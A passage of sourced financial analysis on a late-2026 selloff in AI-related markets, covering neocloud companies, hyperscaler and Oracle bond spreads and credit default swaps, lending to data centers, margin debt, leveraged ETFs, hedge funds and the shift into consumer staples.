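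Three brokerages then cut their price targets (the prices they expect shares to reach) for IREN. Cantor Fitzgerald lowered its target from $99 to $47, according to EconoTimes' *Three Brokerages Lower IREN Price Targets After AI Cloud Revenue Jump* (2026). The new target was still more than twice the share price that week.

IREN's co-chief executive, Daniel Roberts, said that investors used to ask how big a contract was and now asked "whether it can be delivered, financed and run at a profit". Customers seem to have shared these concerns. Microsoft reportedly began overseeing projects more closely at Nebius, IREN and Nscale, a British neocloud. Closer oversight may help projects finish on time, but it also suggested to investors that one of the industry's most important customers was worried about delays.

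On 23 November Nvidia's decision to reinstate Jensen Huang set off a rally in neocloud shares and in CoreWeave's bonds. The rally faded within a day, and by midday on 24 November IREN was down 15%, CoreWeave 14% and Nebius 13%, compared with 8% for Nvidia. Moadel attributes the fall in neoclouds mainly to investors taking quick profits in the most volatile AI stocks. This is plausible, since no major news about the neoclouds' own finances came out that morning.

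### Did the most indebted companies fall most?

IREN fell slightly more than its rivals on 24 November, although it had the least debt. This is weak evidence against the debt explanation, because the gap was only one or two percentage points at midday and IREN's debt is small only in dollar terms.

IREN had the most debt relative to revenue of the three companies. Its $4 billion of net debt was about 4.4 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, compared with 3.2 times for CoreWeave and about 2.6 times for Nebius, using Nebius's June debt. The other two figures don't subtract cash, so the gap would be wider on a like-for-like basis. IREN also still had to raise another $6 billion.

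Debt explains Nebius's fall less well. Up to the morning of 5 November, CoreWeave had fallen further than Nebius, as its larger debt would suggest. Over the next 19 days the order reversed, as CoreWeave lost another 14% and Nebius another 40%. IREN lost about 42% between the weekend of 7–8 November and midday on 24 November.

One likely reason is that investors had begun to focus less on existing debts and more on the money each company still had to raise. CoreWeave had just said that customers and suppliers would provide most of its funding for 2027, while Nebius had announced a huge spending plan and IREN had a large gap in its funding. The companies rank differently by future funding needs than by existing debt.

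Investors may also have sold Nebius because it had risen so much. Even after its fall, its shares were up 2% for the year on 24 November, while CoreWeave's were down 42%. When a share price has nearly tripled in nine months, investors are counting on years of very fast growth, and a disappointing forecast can make the price fall sharply whether or not the company has borrowed. Three companies are too few to separate this effect from worries about funding.

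### The bullish reply

People who still favored neocloud stocks could point out that the companies had no trouble finding customers. CoreWeave's backlog grew 27% in three months, to about nine years of revenue at the current pace. Nebius's chief executive, Arkady Volozh, said the company could sell all of its 2027 capacity immediately. Nebius was holding some back for short-term customers, who pay more.

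Rental prices were rising too. CoreWeave's managers said their prices had risen by about 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter. Older Nvidia chips rented for 30% to 50% more than in the second quarter. If that continued, it would answer one of the main objections to neoclouds, that their chips lose value before the companies have paid off the loans. But Global Data Center Hub notes that these figures come from company remarks on a call with analysts, not from a published price index.

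CoreWeave was also getting closer to covering its interest. The table uses adjusted operating profit, which leaves out the cost of paying employees in shares. The fourth-quarter figures are the midpoints of the company's forecasts, calculated from Global Data Center Hub's ranges.

| Quarter of 2026 | Adjusted operating profit | Interest | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | $128 million | $640 million | $512 million |
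| Third | $379 million | $846 million | $467 million |
| Fourth (forecast) | $797 million | $1,100 million | $303 million |

If profit kept growing this much faster than interest, CoreWeave could cover its interest sometime in 2027, but it would still need outside money for new construction.

That outcome depends first on how long computing power stays scarce. CoreWeave raised its forecasts for revenue and profit but not for the power it expected to have running at year-end, so the improvement came largely from higher prices. Prices could fall again when other companies finish their data centers, while CoreWeave's debt payments would stay the same. Long contracts would protect part of its income, but not the income from the short-term rentals that had helped its profit margin.

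Backlog also becomes revenue only if the sites open. CoreWeave had 2.9 gigawatts under contract but not yet running. More than 1.3 gigawatts of its contracted power was outside the United States, in countries such as India, Indonesia and Spain, and the company has little control over grid connections and permits there.

Finally, prepayments move part of the financing problem from the neocloud to its customers, so they work only as long as those customers have cash to spare. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits over the three months after its results, more than enough to cover another quarter like the third. More than $3 billion of that was for equipment already running, so the company did not have to finish new sites to earn it. But OpenAI was losing money and its sales had stalled, and some of the richest technology companies were spending more cash than they brought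 in.

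## What did the bond and loan markets show?

By early December, lenders were demanding far more interest from weak AI borrowers than in the summer, while the richest technology companies could still borrow tens of billions of dollars at little extra cost. Over three months, the median spread on Oracle's bonds (their extra yield over government bonds) rose by 178 basis points (1.78 percentage points). For Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the median rise was 15 basis points. Both figures come from a Reuters analysis of 110 bonds, which The News International's *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (2026) summarizes.

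### How lenders price a company's debt

A credit spread is the yield on a company's bond minus the yield on a government bond of similar maturity. Lenders want this extra yield mainly because the company may default, and partly because its bonds are harder to sell quickly. On 29 October Microsoft sold ten-year bonds yielding 5.55%, a spread of 65 basis points over Treasuries (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans*).

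Rating agencies such as S&P and Moody's grade the risk of default. Grades from AAA down to BBB- count as investment grade, and anything lower is high yield, or junk. The boundary matters because many pension funds, insurers and bond funds are allowed to own little or no junk.

A company that already has bonds on the market usually has to offer slightly more on new ones. This extra yield is the new-issue concession. If the old bonds yield 5.50% and the new ones 5.68%, the concession is 18 basis points. On a $25 billion sale, that costs:

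0.0018 × $25 billion = $45 million a year

Interest on $25 billion at 5.55% is nearly $1.4 billion a year, so the 18-basis-point concession adds only about 3% to the bill. The concession matters more to the company's existing bondholders, because their bonds tend to fall in price until they yield as much as the new ones. On a ten-year bond, an extra 18 basis points of yield lowers the price by about 1.3%, roughly what a 65-basis-point spread earns in two years.

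### Lenders grew cautious before shareholders did

On 22 September, two weeks before the stock market's record high, Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) reported that investment-grade buyers were wary of AI companies' bonds but bid eagerly for those of banks and industrial companies.

Worldwide sales of AI debt also fell, from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to a chart in Parekh's (2026) *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*. Monthly totals depend heavily on a few huge deals, so the drop doesn't prove that lenders had withdrawn. But by 16 October, financiers were openly doubting that all the AI spending could pay off, according to Mills's (2026) *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects*.

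### $67 billion in about a week

The largest companies then borrowed more than ever. In about a week starting 29 October, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle sold $67 billion of bonds in five deals. This brought their total for the year to $296 billion, according to 华尔街见闻's summary of research by Goldman Sachs credit strategist Amanda Lynam.

Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) reports that Goldman had expected $250 billion for all of 2026. The Chinese summary gives the forecast as $25 billion, which can't be right because Microsoft alone borrowed that much in one day.

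Atkins counts only the bonds that the five companies sold in the US market, which totaled $182 billion by 30 October. The same companies sold $93.3 billion in 2025 and less than $17 billion in 2024.

Lynam said the surge happened because the five companies together had spent more cash in the third quarter than their operations brought in, and because some of them were borrowing early for 2027 in case lenders became less willing. Meta said in a regulatory filing that it needed to secure capital before its competitors used up the available sources. When several giant companies rush to borrow for this reason, they help cause the shortage they fear.

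AI companies were also paying more to borrow. Their concessions averaged about 18 basis points in the first days of November, compared with less than 7 for other companies and about 8 for AI companies since the start of 2025. The November average probably covers only a handful of deals, so the direction is more reliable than the exact number.

Goldman expected hyperscalers to sell about $440 billion of bonds in 2027 (Reuters gives $420 billion). It also expected about $300 billion of project debt, which a separate company borrows to build a particular data center and repays from the rent. The total, about $740 billion, excludes borrowing by neoclouds, chipmakers and electricity companies.

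The total could grow, because hyperscalers have promised to pay for much more than their balance sheets show. Lynam counted $1.7 trillion of lease commitments, more than three quarters of them for leases that had not yet begun, and $1.9 trillion of other purchase commitments. Of the purchases, $685 billion fall due by the end of 2027. Analysts' capital spending forecasts already include part of this money. But if operations don't bring in enough cash to pay the rest, the companies will have to borrow or sell shares.

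### Microsoft could borrow easily, but not quite as cheaply as before

Microsoft and Johnson & Johnson are the only public US companies with the top rating, AAA, from both Moody's and S&P. Microsoft had not sold investment-grade bonds in the United States for more than nine years, and Goldman had not expected it to borrow that quarter. According to *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says* (Azhar, 2026), Microsoft was also the only hyperscaler that still expected its operations to cover its capital spending. The day before the sale, its finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that Microsoft would raise outside money when the terms were attractive, to preserve its cash and flexibility.

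*Storslam för Microsoft* (Söderlund, 2026) reports that investors ordered more than four times as many bonds as Microsoft was selling. That figure overstates demand somewhat, because investors who expect to get only part of an order often ask for more than they want. Still, the spread on the ten-year bonds was lower than the 85 basis points Microsoft had paid in 2017.

Other prices suggest that buyers wanted some extra yield to take new bonds. Microsoft's new 30-year bonds had a spread of 95 basis points, while a similar bond from 2017 was trading at 74. The 21-basis-point gap is close to Goldman's average concession, but the two bonds are not perfectly comparable because the older one pays a lower rate of interest. The older bond's spread had also widened by about 15 basis points since the start of October.

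Microsoft initially proposed a spread of up to 135 basis points on its 40-year bonds. According to InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026), this was about the same as the spread on comparable Alphabet and Amazon bonds, even though Microsoft's credit rating is the best in the country and higher than theirs.

Yuri Seliger, a credit analyst at Bank of America, told Reuters that the average spread on hyperscalers' ten-year bonds had widened by about 50 basis points over the year to early November, compared with about 20 for high-quality industrial companies outside AI. In September the rating agency Moody's noted that hyperscalers' financial commitments had grown roughly eightfold since 2023, to $2.8 trillion. In late October S&P lowered its outlook for the ratings of Meta and the chipmaker Broadcom, partly because of obligations that don't appear on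 their balance sheets.

Goldman did not expect such warnings to shut these companies out of the bond market. Most of them had ratings high enough to fall several grades and still be investment grade, though Oracle did not.

### Oracle's bonds came to trade like junk

In July, S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, one step above junk. At the time, Oracle had about $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's index of US investment-grade debt, more than any other company outside finance, according to 赵 in *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*.

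If Oracle lost its investment-grade status, funds that track Bloomberg's investment-grade index would have to sell its bonds, and junk-bond buyers would have to absorb one of the largest amounts of debt ever downgraded to junk. Bloomberg uses the middle of three agencies' ratings, so another cut by S&P would not necessarily remove Oracle from the index.

The price of insuring Oracle's debt for five years with a credit default swap (CDS) rose more than sixfold in about a year. The prices for 12 November and a year earlier come from *AI Patient Zero* by Dubitsky (2026), a critic of Oracle.

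| Date | Price of a five-year Oracle CDS, in basis points | News |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Under 60 | |
| 27 March 2026 | 198 | |
| July 2026 | 198 | S&P had just cut Oracle's rating |
| Late October 2026 | About 275 | Hyperscalers began a wave of bond sales |
| 12 November 2026 | About 300 | |
| 3 December 2026 | 364 | |
| 4 December 2026 | 385 | Report that OpenAI's sales were far below target |

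The price of five-year credit default swaps on Oracle's debt was a record 384.87 basis points on 4 December, according to 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换利差升至历史新高* (2026), which cites the data company Markit. The same day, the yield on Oracle's bonds due in 2031 reached 8.47%, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. Microsoft had just borrowed for five years at 5.20%. On $25 billion of debt, the difference of 3.27 percentage points would cost Oracle more than $800 million a year, about 18 times as much as the concession in the earlier example.

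The average high-yield bond yielded 8.41% in mid-October. Investors were therefore treating Oracle much like an ordinary junk borrower, although S&P still rated it investment grade.

A CDS price of 385 basis points implies a 27% chance of default within five years, by the method used for CoreWeave in the previous section. As with CoreWeave, the true risk is probably lower. Meta's CDS cost 116 basis points in late October, which implies a 9% chance by the same method. That is hard to believe of such a profitable company.

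Dubitsky thinks Oracle's rating should be six steps lower, deep in junk territory. He calculates that its debts are 9.3 times its yearly earnings if leases and similar commitments count as debt, while an investment-grade rating normally requires a ratio of about three. He argued in December 2025 that Oracle could lose its investment-grade rating, and S&P's cut in July took it most of the way to junk. But his ratio includes contracts for data centers that don't earn anything yet, so it compares future obligations with present income.

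Much depends on whether OpenAI can pay. Dubitsky puts OpenAI's share of Oracle's $664 billion of committed future revenue at about 45%, which matches the $300 billion contract. Bondholders are suing Oracle, alleging that it hid this risk from them. In early December, a Manhattan judge refused to dismiss the suit (Ehsan, 2026, *Oracle to Face Bondholders Who Say It Hid Its OpenAI Risk*). The ruling doesn't establish that Oracle misled anyone, but the next stage of the case could force the company to disclose more about its dependence on OpenAI.

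### Data center projects and the junk market

Investors consider data center projects the riskiest AI debt because the owner pays for land and equipment long before collecting rent. The News International reports that the median spread on the projects' bonds widened by 118 basis points in three months, compared with 30 for chipmakers and 18 for the big cloud companies. The changes varied widely within these groups, and Oracle's spread widened by 178 basis points.

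AI companies reportedly sold no new high-yield bonds between the end of September and mid-November. The neocloud Nebius considered selling one in September but dropped the idea in October, according to Reuters. It took a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citigroup instead, so at least some of the riskier companies could still borrow.

By late October, some bonds and loans for AI construction, including CoreWeave's, had double-digit yields (金融界, *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消*, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX competes with neoclouds in building AI data centers, warned that hundreds of them could fail because they were struggling to raise money.

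Lynam expected high-yield buyers to spend the next few weeks working out what AI debt was worth and to look closely at the quality of each project's main customer. A bond that depends on rent from Microsoft is a very different investment from one that depends on rent from a young company with no profits, even if the buildings are identical.

### Banks became reluctant to lend

A bank that arranges a large data center loan usually plans to keep only part of it and sell the rest to other banks, insurers and investment funds. If those buyers don't want it, the bank must either hold more of the loan than it intended or sell at a loss. Dubitsky cites reports that an $18 billion loan for an Oracle-linked data center in New Mexico was trading at about 90 cents on the dollar, so a bank selling at that price would lose about 10% of the amount it sold.

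In early November several bankers and credit investors told Reuters that some banks had become reluctant to finance more AI deals, even with guarantees from companies such as Google and Anthropic. Two of them said the change had come in the previous few days, after the election and the stock market's plunge. This was probably a sharper version of the retreat Mills had reported three weeks earlier.

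In many deals, a chipmaker promises to cover the debt that pays for its chips and the rent on the building if the AI company cannot. These guarantees had been a large part of the loans' appeal, and lenders had treated the loans as almost as safe as lending to the chipmaker itself. But a guarantee also moves the risk of a failed project onto the guarantor. Analysts at the trading firm Citadel Securities did not predict a credit crunch, but they warned clients that even the technology giants could be drawn into the trouble this way, according to 金融界.

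Lenders were also reading contracts more carefully. Reuters reports that they were testing whether projects could survive a recession and checking when a large customer could reduce its commitment or leave. If a builder misses a deadline, its customer may have the right to cancel, so a loan that looks safe because of the tenant's reputation may depend on the site getting its power connection on time.

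Some banks already held a lot of this debt. "Debt investors' books have become full," said Chris Poggi, a finance partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray. At JPMorgan Chase, the category of property loans that includes data centers had reached $29 billion, or 12% of its commercial property lending, up from 8% three years earlier. The category also includes other kinds of building, so the bank's lending to data centers was smaller.

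### Could private lenders fill the gap?

Private credit funds raise money from pension funds, insurers and other large investors and lend it directly to companies. They usually hold the loans until repayment, so they depend less on finding a buyer. Goldman saw them as a backup if banks could not sell their loans.

Private investors appear to have had ample money for data centers. Private investment funds of all kinds had raised $4.6 trillion that they had not yet invested, although most of these funds buy companies or property and can't simply switch to lending. Since the start of 2025, private investors had provided more than $225 billion for data centers, not counting deals secured on chips. That is about $120 billion a year, or 40% of the project debt Goldman expected in 2027. Private investors would need to replace only the part that banks and bond buyers refused.

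Defaults on private loans had also just reached a record high, according to Goldman, and funds with losses elsewhere may be less willing to make huge construction loans. Private loans rarely trade, so outsiders learn about trouble late, and the lack of low prices in this market is poor evidence that the loans are sound.

### Spreads on the broad market stayed low

According to Goldman, the average spread on dollar bonds on 4 November was about 89 basis points for investment-grade companies and 324 for high-yield ones, slightly below the March 2026 highs of 93 and 335. In the panic of March 2020, the same spreads reached roughly 400 and 1,100. Goldman's figures predate the stock market's plunge on 5 November, but the bank still expected spreads to rise only slightly above their March 2026 highs by early December.

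A company pays the Treasury yield plus the spread, so borrowing can be expensive even when spreads are low. Microsoft's spread on ten-year bonds was lower than in 2017, but its interest rate was 5.55% instead of 3.3% because Treasury yields had risen so much. A neocloud that has to refinance also faces a higher interest bill, mostly for the same reason.

Low spreads show that investors were not expecting widespread corporate failures. They also weaken any comparison with 2008, when investors doubted the banks and even sound companies struggled to borrow.

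### Too many bonds, or fear of default?

Spreads on a company's debt can widen because buyers fear it won't repay. They can also widen when buyers are sure it will repay but already own enough of its debt, since most bond funds limit how much they lend to one borrower or industry. For AI companies, a glut of bonds ends when borrowing slows or yields attract new buyers, but fear of default ends only when the borrower's finances improve.

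The two explanations predict different things:

| Evidence | If there are too many bonds | If lenders fear default | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which spreads widen most | Those of the biggest new borrowers | Those of companies short of cash | Oracle's rose by 178 basis points, the other four hyperscalers' by 15 |
| What a very safe borrower pays | A large concession | Almost none | Microsoft paid roughly 21 basis points extra on 30-year bonds |
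| Bad news about a customer, with no new bonds | Little change | A jump in the cost of default insurance | Oracle's CDS rose 21 basis points on 4 December |
| A few weeks with little new borrowing | Spreads narrow | Weak borrowers' spreads stay wide | Not yet known |

Both factors clearly mattered, but for different borrowers. Almost nobody doubts that Microsoft will repay its debts, so the quantity of AI bonds on offer best explains its concession. Companies worldwide sold a record $6.61 trillion of bonds in 2026, and InternetUA's figures imply that data center developers and large cloud companies sold less than 5% of them. But their deals were unusually large. AI accounted for about two thirds of the $501 billion that companies raised through dollar investment-grade bond sales of more than $10 billion each.

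The returns help explain why buyers were tiring. After ten months, investment-grade bonds had earned investors only 0.1 percentage points more than Treasuries, and high-yield bonds had earned nothing extra. Goldman now preferred bonds rated BBB to those rated A or AA. Because BBB bonds are more likely to default, this suggests Goldman was less worried about defaults than about highly rated technology companies issuing more bonds.

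An oversupply of bonds cannot explain most of the rise in Oracle's spread. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each sold bonds in at least one $25 billion deal during the year, as Oracle did, but their spreads rose only 15 basis points, compared with 178 for Oracle. If those 15 points measure the effect of oversupply, the other 163 points of Oracle's rise reflect doubts about Oracle.

That division is approximate. The Reuters analysis covers bonds due between 2029 and 2033, but hyperscalers also sell many 30- and 40-year bonds, for which the glut may be worse. Buyers with too much to choose from may also reject the weakest borrowers first. A neocloud or a developer with a half-built data center may then default because it can't borrow the money to finish its sites.

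December should be a better test, because companies usually sell few bonds late in the year. Goldman expected the lull to narrow spreads slightly. If Microsoft's and Alphabet's spreads narrow while Oracle's stay near their early December level, lenders' main worry about Oracle will be whether it can repay its debt, and a slowdown in bond sales won't lower its borrowing costs.

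## Did investors' borrowing make the fall worse?

Investors' borrowing probably deepened the losses on the worst days, but most of the evidence is indirect. Leveraged funds had to sell when chip stocks plunged, because they promise a fixed multiple of each day's return. Loans from brokers were close to a record before the fall, but the latest figures available in early December only ran to the end of October, before the two worst days.

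### How a margin loan forces people to sell

A margin loan is money an investor borrows from a broker, with the securities in the account as collateral. US rules generally let investors borrow up to half the price of the shares they buy. After the purchase, the investor's equity (the value of the shares minus the loan) must stay above a minimum percentage of the shares' value, called the maintenance requirement. The usual minimum is 25%, though many brokers require more, especially on volatile stocks.

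Suppose an investor buys $100 of shares with $50 of savings and $50 of borrowed money. If the price falls 20%, the shares are worth $80 and the loan is still $50, so the investor's equity has dropped from $50 to $30, a loss of 40%. With a 25% requirement, the broker demands more money once the shares are worth less than about $66.70:

(66.67 − 50) / 66.67 ≈ 25%

This demand is called a margin call. If the shares are worth $60, the investor has $10 of equity and needs $15. Paying in $5 would make up the difference. An investor with no spare cash has to sell $20 of shares and use the money to repay part of the loan, which leaves $40 of shares and $30 of debt. If the investor does neither, the broker can sell the shares.

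These sales can lower the price and cause further sales. The investor who sold $20 of shares is now at the 25% minimum. If the price falls another 5%, the remaining shares are worth $38, and the investor has to sell $6 more. The lower price also triggers margin calls on other accounts. The selling ends when enough buyers with money of their own find the price attractive, or when the most indebted investors have nothing left to sell.

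In this example, a margin call takes a drop of a third. The Nasdaq Composite fell only 18.1% from its record to its lowest close, but Nvidia was about 48% below its October high on 20 November. Shares bought for $100 at that high would have been worth $52, just $2 more than the loan. CoreWeave and Nebius fell even further. Brokers must have made margin calls to some people who had bought AI stocks near the peak with a lot of borrowed money. Long-term holders with large gains could withstand much bigger falls before a margin call, unless they had borrowed against those gains too.

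### How much investors owed their brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, publishes the month-end total of customers' margin loans. FINRA's *Margin Statistics* shows that the total rose 23%, from $1.221 trillion in March 2026 to a record $1.502 trillion in June.

The May, June and July figures below come from FINRA's table. The August and September figures are calculated from the percentage changes in *Wall Street's Borrowing Binge Is Slowing* (Ehsan, 2026). The October figure comes from a blog post, *Wall Street is loaded up on margin debt* (Mark, 2026), and its growth rate is consistent with FINRA's balance for October 2025.

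| End of month, 2026 | Margin debt | Growth from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| May | $1,416 billion | 53.7% |
| June | $1,502 billion | 49.0% |
| July | $1,417 billion | 38.6% |
| August | About $1,454 billion | About 37% |
| September | About $1,480 billion | 31.4% |
| October | About $1,448 billion | About 22% |

Margin debt usually reaches new records as the stock market grows, so the dollar total makes the danger look greater than it is. Continuum Economics' *Margin Call* puts the June record at about 1.5% of the value of the US stock market and 4.6% of yearly US economic output. If the market was worth as much at the end of October as in June, October's margin debt was between 1.4% and 1.5% of the market's value.

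Comparing borrowing with market value can also understate the risk, because share prices and borrowing tend to rise together. If prices fell 20% and borrowing stayed the same, the ratio would rise from 1.5% to 1.9%. The average also doesn't show who owes the money. The most important figure here is how much of the debt is secured on AI stocks, which FINRA doesn't publish.

In June 2026, the uninvested cash in investors' margin accounts equaled 15% of their margin debt, down from 19% in August 2024. Over that period the debt rose 88%, while the cash rose 47%, from $152 billion to $223 billion, according to FINRA. The ratio is only a rough guide to whether investors could meet margin calls, because one customer's cash can't meet another's call and many people keep savings outside their brokerage accounts.

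The October figure shows little sign that investors rushed to repay their loans. The balance fell by about $32 billion that month, far less than the $85 billion decline in July, after which the stock market rose to new records. But the October figure leaves out some of that month's selling, because FINRA counts trades when they settle, normally one business day later. Sales on 30 October, when Intel fell nearly 30%, would appear in the November figure.

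### Does slower borrowing predict a fall?

On 23 October Paul Ciana, a Bank of America strategist who studies patterns in market data, warned that margin debt was growing much more slowly than in May. He said slowdowns after extreme growth had accompanied earlier market peaks. EconoTimes' *U.S. Margin Debt Growth Slows to 31.4% but Stays Near Record* (2026) reports that margin debt had grown faster than in May only three times since 1998, in 2000, 2007 and 2021, and stocks fell after each.

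Investors' borrowing could plausibly have made the fall worse. Investors use new margin loans to buy shares, so when borrowing slows, the market loses some buyers. If prices then fall, margin calls force some borrowers to sell.

The slowdown was also real, with margin debt rising only 4.6% between May and September 2026, compared with 22% over the same months of 2025. The tariff selloff had reduced margin debt in the spring of 2025, which slightly inflated the growth rate for May 2026, but the balance that month was still 51% higher than in January 2025, before the selloff.

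Still, three earlier cases are too few to establish a rule, and the losses varied widely. The S&P 500 lost roughly half its value after the peaks of 2000 and 2007, but about a quarter in 2022. The indicator also gave no warning of the 2020 crash or the 2025 tariff selloff, because debt growth had not been extreme before either. And debt can't grow by more than 50% a year for long, so its growth was bound to slow whether or not stocks were about to fall.

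In a broader test, Continuum Economics built a vulnerability index from the size of margin debt relative to the economy, how far the debt was above trend and how long it had stayed there. The index was high around the crash of 1987, the dot-com peak and the global financial crisis. It was also above 80 out of 100 in early 2014, when the market did no worse than stall.

Over the full history, adding margin debt to simpler information, such as recent price changes and valuations, did not reliably improve forecasts of large falls. Margin debt seemed more useful after 1997, but Continuum Economics found too few separate crashes to trust that result. The firm's margin debt reading for June 2026 was in the top tenth of its history. The firm took this as a sign that a shock could do more damage, but not of when one would come.

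A change in the data in February 2010 also complicates long comparisons. According to Advisor Perspectives, a financial website, the earlier figures combine separate data from the New York Stock Exchange and FINRA. This should barely affect the growth rates Ciana compares, because each uses two balances from before the change or two from after it.

Ciana's timing was mixed. On 29 June he warned of a possible correction in the third quarter, but the S&P 500 did not enter one until 20 November. His October note came more than two weeks after the market's peak, partly because FINRA usually publishes its figures in the third week of the following month. The July figure, available in August, already showed a clear slowdown, so investors could have had a warning before the peak. Ciana also said that stocks typically rise after midterm elections unless more severe risks materialize, which is so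 broad an exception that almost any result would be consistent with his statement.

### Leveraged funds had to sell into the fall

Most leveraged funds are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which people buy and sell like shares. Their managers have to adjust the funds' investments every day to keep to the promised multiple.

Suppose a triple-leveraged chip fund has $100 of its investors' money and $300 of exposure to chip stocks. If those stocks fall 10%, the fund loses $30, which leaves it with $70 of investors' money and $270 of exposure. Three times $70 is $210, so the fund has to sell $60 of exposure.

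Funds that bet against stocks also have to sell after a fall, so their trades add to those of bullish funds instead of offsetting them. A fund that promises twice the opposite of the index's return starts with $100 and a $200 bet against chip stocks. After the same 10% fall, it has $120 and its bet has shrunk to $180, but it needs a bet of $240, so it sells another $60 of exposure.

Before the autumn selling, the Bloomberg strategist Simon White estimated that these adjustments exceeded $50 billion on some days, according to 李's *杠杆ETF爆炸式增长，对美股的影响已不容忽视*. US leveraged and inverse stock ETFs then had nearly $200 billion of assets, with the largest bets in chip and technology stocks. Their managers usually trade in the last few minutes of the day, when a large order can move prices sharply.

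When the chip index fell 12.25% on 5 November, a triple-leveraged chip fund had to sell about $735 million for every $1 billion of assets it had that morning. An estimate for all leveraged funds is much rougher. Mark cites a Federal Reserve figure of more than $170 billion for their assets. If the investments behind them fell 5.5%, like the Nasdaq, the funds had to sell about $19 billion if they all promised twice the index's return, and $56 billion if they all promised three times. Even the lower figure, for one day, is more than half the decline in margin debt for all of October.

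Money from new investors can offset these sales. Ehsan reports that the largest triple-leveraged chip fund took in a record $9 billion in two weeks in October. To invest that money at triple leverage, its managers would have had to buy about $27 billion of exposure to chip stocks, which may have supported those stocks for part of October. The inflow also made the fund larger, which could have increased its forced sales in November.

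On 5 November the chip index's losses grew as the day went on, which is consistent with these funds selling late in the day, but ordinary panic could have produced the same pattern. These funds also had to buy on days when stocks rebounded, so they help explain the size of the swings in both directions better than the two-month decline.

### Hedge funds lost money together

Hedge funds are private funds that often borrow to enlarge their bets. Their gross assets, which include assets bought with borrowed money, rose from $3.9 trillion in early 2013 to $12.6 trillion in early 2026, according to a chart in Peck's (2026) *IMF paper warns of hedge fund risks*. Subtracting what they owe leaves roughly $4 trillion. Much of the borrowing pays for trades in government bonds, so these totals don't measure bets on AI.

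In calm markets, hedge funds often buy what others want to sell. But funds with similar investments may all sell at once when they face losses or withdrawals, according to International Monetary Fund research summarized in *Crowded hedge fund trades can deepen market falls* (Nordqvist, 2026).

On one day in the first week of November, hedge funds that specialized in stocks, bonds and economic trends all lost money. Nishant Kumar, who covers hedge funds for Bloomberg, said he had never seen a day like it in 16 years. Losses had varied widely in October. *Is the AI Trade Broken, or Did Hedge Funds Just Get Squeezed?* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that the large fund Millennium lost 2.3% that month, while Vara, which focuses on AI, lost 33% but was still up for the year.

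When many funds lose money at the same time, it shows that they held the same investments, but not that lenders forced them to sell. A fund may also sell because its own managers set strict limits on losses. Reports from prime brokers, the banks that lend to hedge funds, could show how quickly funds reduced their borrowing and which stocks they sold. Without those figures for November, the evidence that hedge funds were forced to sell comes largely from accounts like Kumar's.

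Michael Ball, a Bloomberg strategist, called the trading in early November "mechanical", but his clearest example was forced buying. Traders who had bet against AI stocks were rushing to close those bets as prices rebounded from the fall of 5 November. Closing such a bet requires buying back the shares, which pushes the price up further. Ball also thought investors had genuine new doubts about financing, free cash flow and electricity.

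Options can add to these swings. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share falls. The dealer who sold the option then loses money and may sell shares to limit the loss. On 10 November investors traded about 1.8 million Nvidia options due to expire the next day, and 55% of them were calls, which gain value when the share rises. These figures show heavy short-term betting, but not whether dealers had to buy or sell shares, because that depends on which side of the trades they took.

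### Signs of forced selling in market prices

Forced selling tends to push prices below what other investors are willing to pay, so prices should recover once it stops. The Nasdaq regained four fifths of its 5 November loss within four sessions, and it rallied again after 20 November. The first rebound is better evidence of forced selling, because Nvidia's reinstatement of Jensen Huang gave investors a new reason to buy during the second, on 23 November. But prices can also rebound after a panic in which nobody was forced to sell.

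Other markets showed little sign of a general rush for cash. Investors who need money urgently often sell whatever they can, including safe assets. They did this in March 2020, when US government bonds briefly fell sharply in price. On 5 November, those bonds rose in price. Consumer staples rose on 20 November, which means many investors were still choosing what to sell.

Forced selling could still have been serious within AI stocks. It could also have spread to other stocks, because an investor with a margin call on Nvidia can raise the money by selling shares in a bank or a drug company. This may have contributed to the broad losses of 19 November, although rising interest rates explain them at least as well.

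FINRA's margin debt balance for November, due in the third week of December, will help a little. In the selloff of early 2025, margin debt fell 9% from the end of January to the end of April, then rose above its January level by June. A similar drop from October's balance would be about $134 billion. But FINRA doesn't separate forced repayments from voluntary ones, and the balance will be for 30 November, five trading sessions after the low. If some investors had by then borrowed again to buy into the rebound, the figure will understate how much others repaid during the fall.

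## Why did investors move into consumer staples?

Investors wanted to own companies whose profits did not depend on AI spending. Makers of soap, food and cigarettes met that need and also paid regular dividends. From October to early December, staples outperformed the Nasdaq-100 by 24 percentage points and the leading chip index by 36. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Wall Street has a new name for its dotcom-bubble-bursting playbook*, takes both figures from Spencer Jakab of *The Wall Street Journal*, who used FactSet data. The leading companies were Walmart, Costco, Tyson Foods, the cigarette maker Altria, Campbell's, Mondelez and Procter & Gamble.

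Only about half of the 24-point gap between consumer staples and the Nasdaq-100 came from staples rising, and the rest came from the Nasdaq-100 falling. There is little evidence that investors moved large sums from technology funds into staples funds.

### What staples offer in a selloff

People buy about as much toothpaste in a recession as in a boom, so analysts can forecast a toothpaste maker's profits fairly well. If a cloud company cancels a data center, the chipmaker loses an order, but detergent sales stay the same. Nationwide strategist Mark Hackett said investors worried about AI had favored companies with "recurring demand, pricing power and relatively stable cash flow". He saw the shift as defensive rather than as a sign that consumer demand had suddenly improved, according to MarketWatch's *Investors' search for safety has made toothpaste stocks more expensive than tech* (2026).

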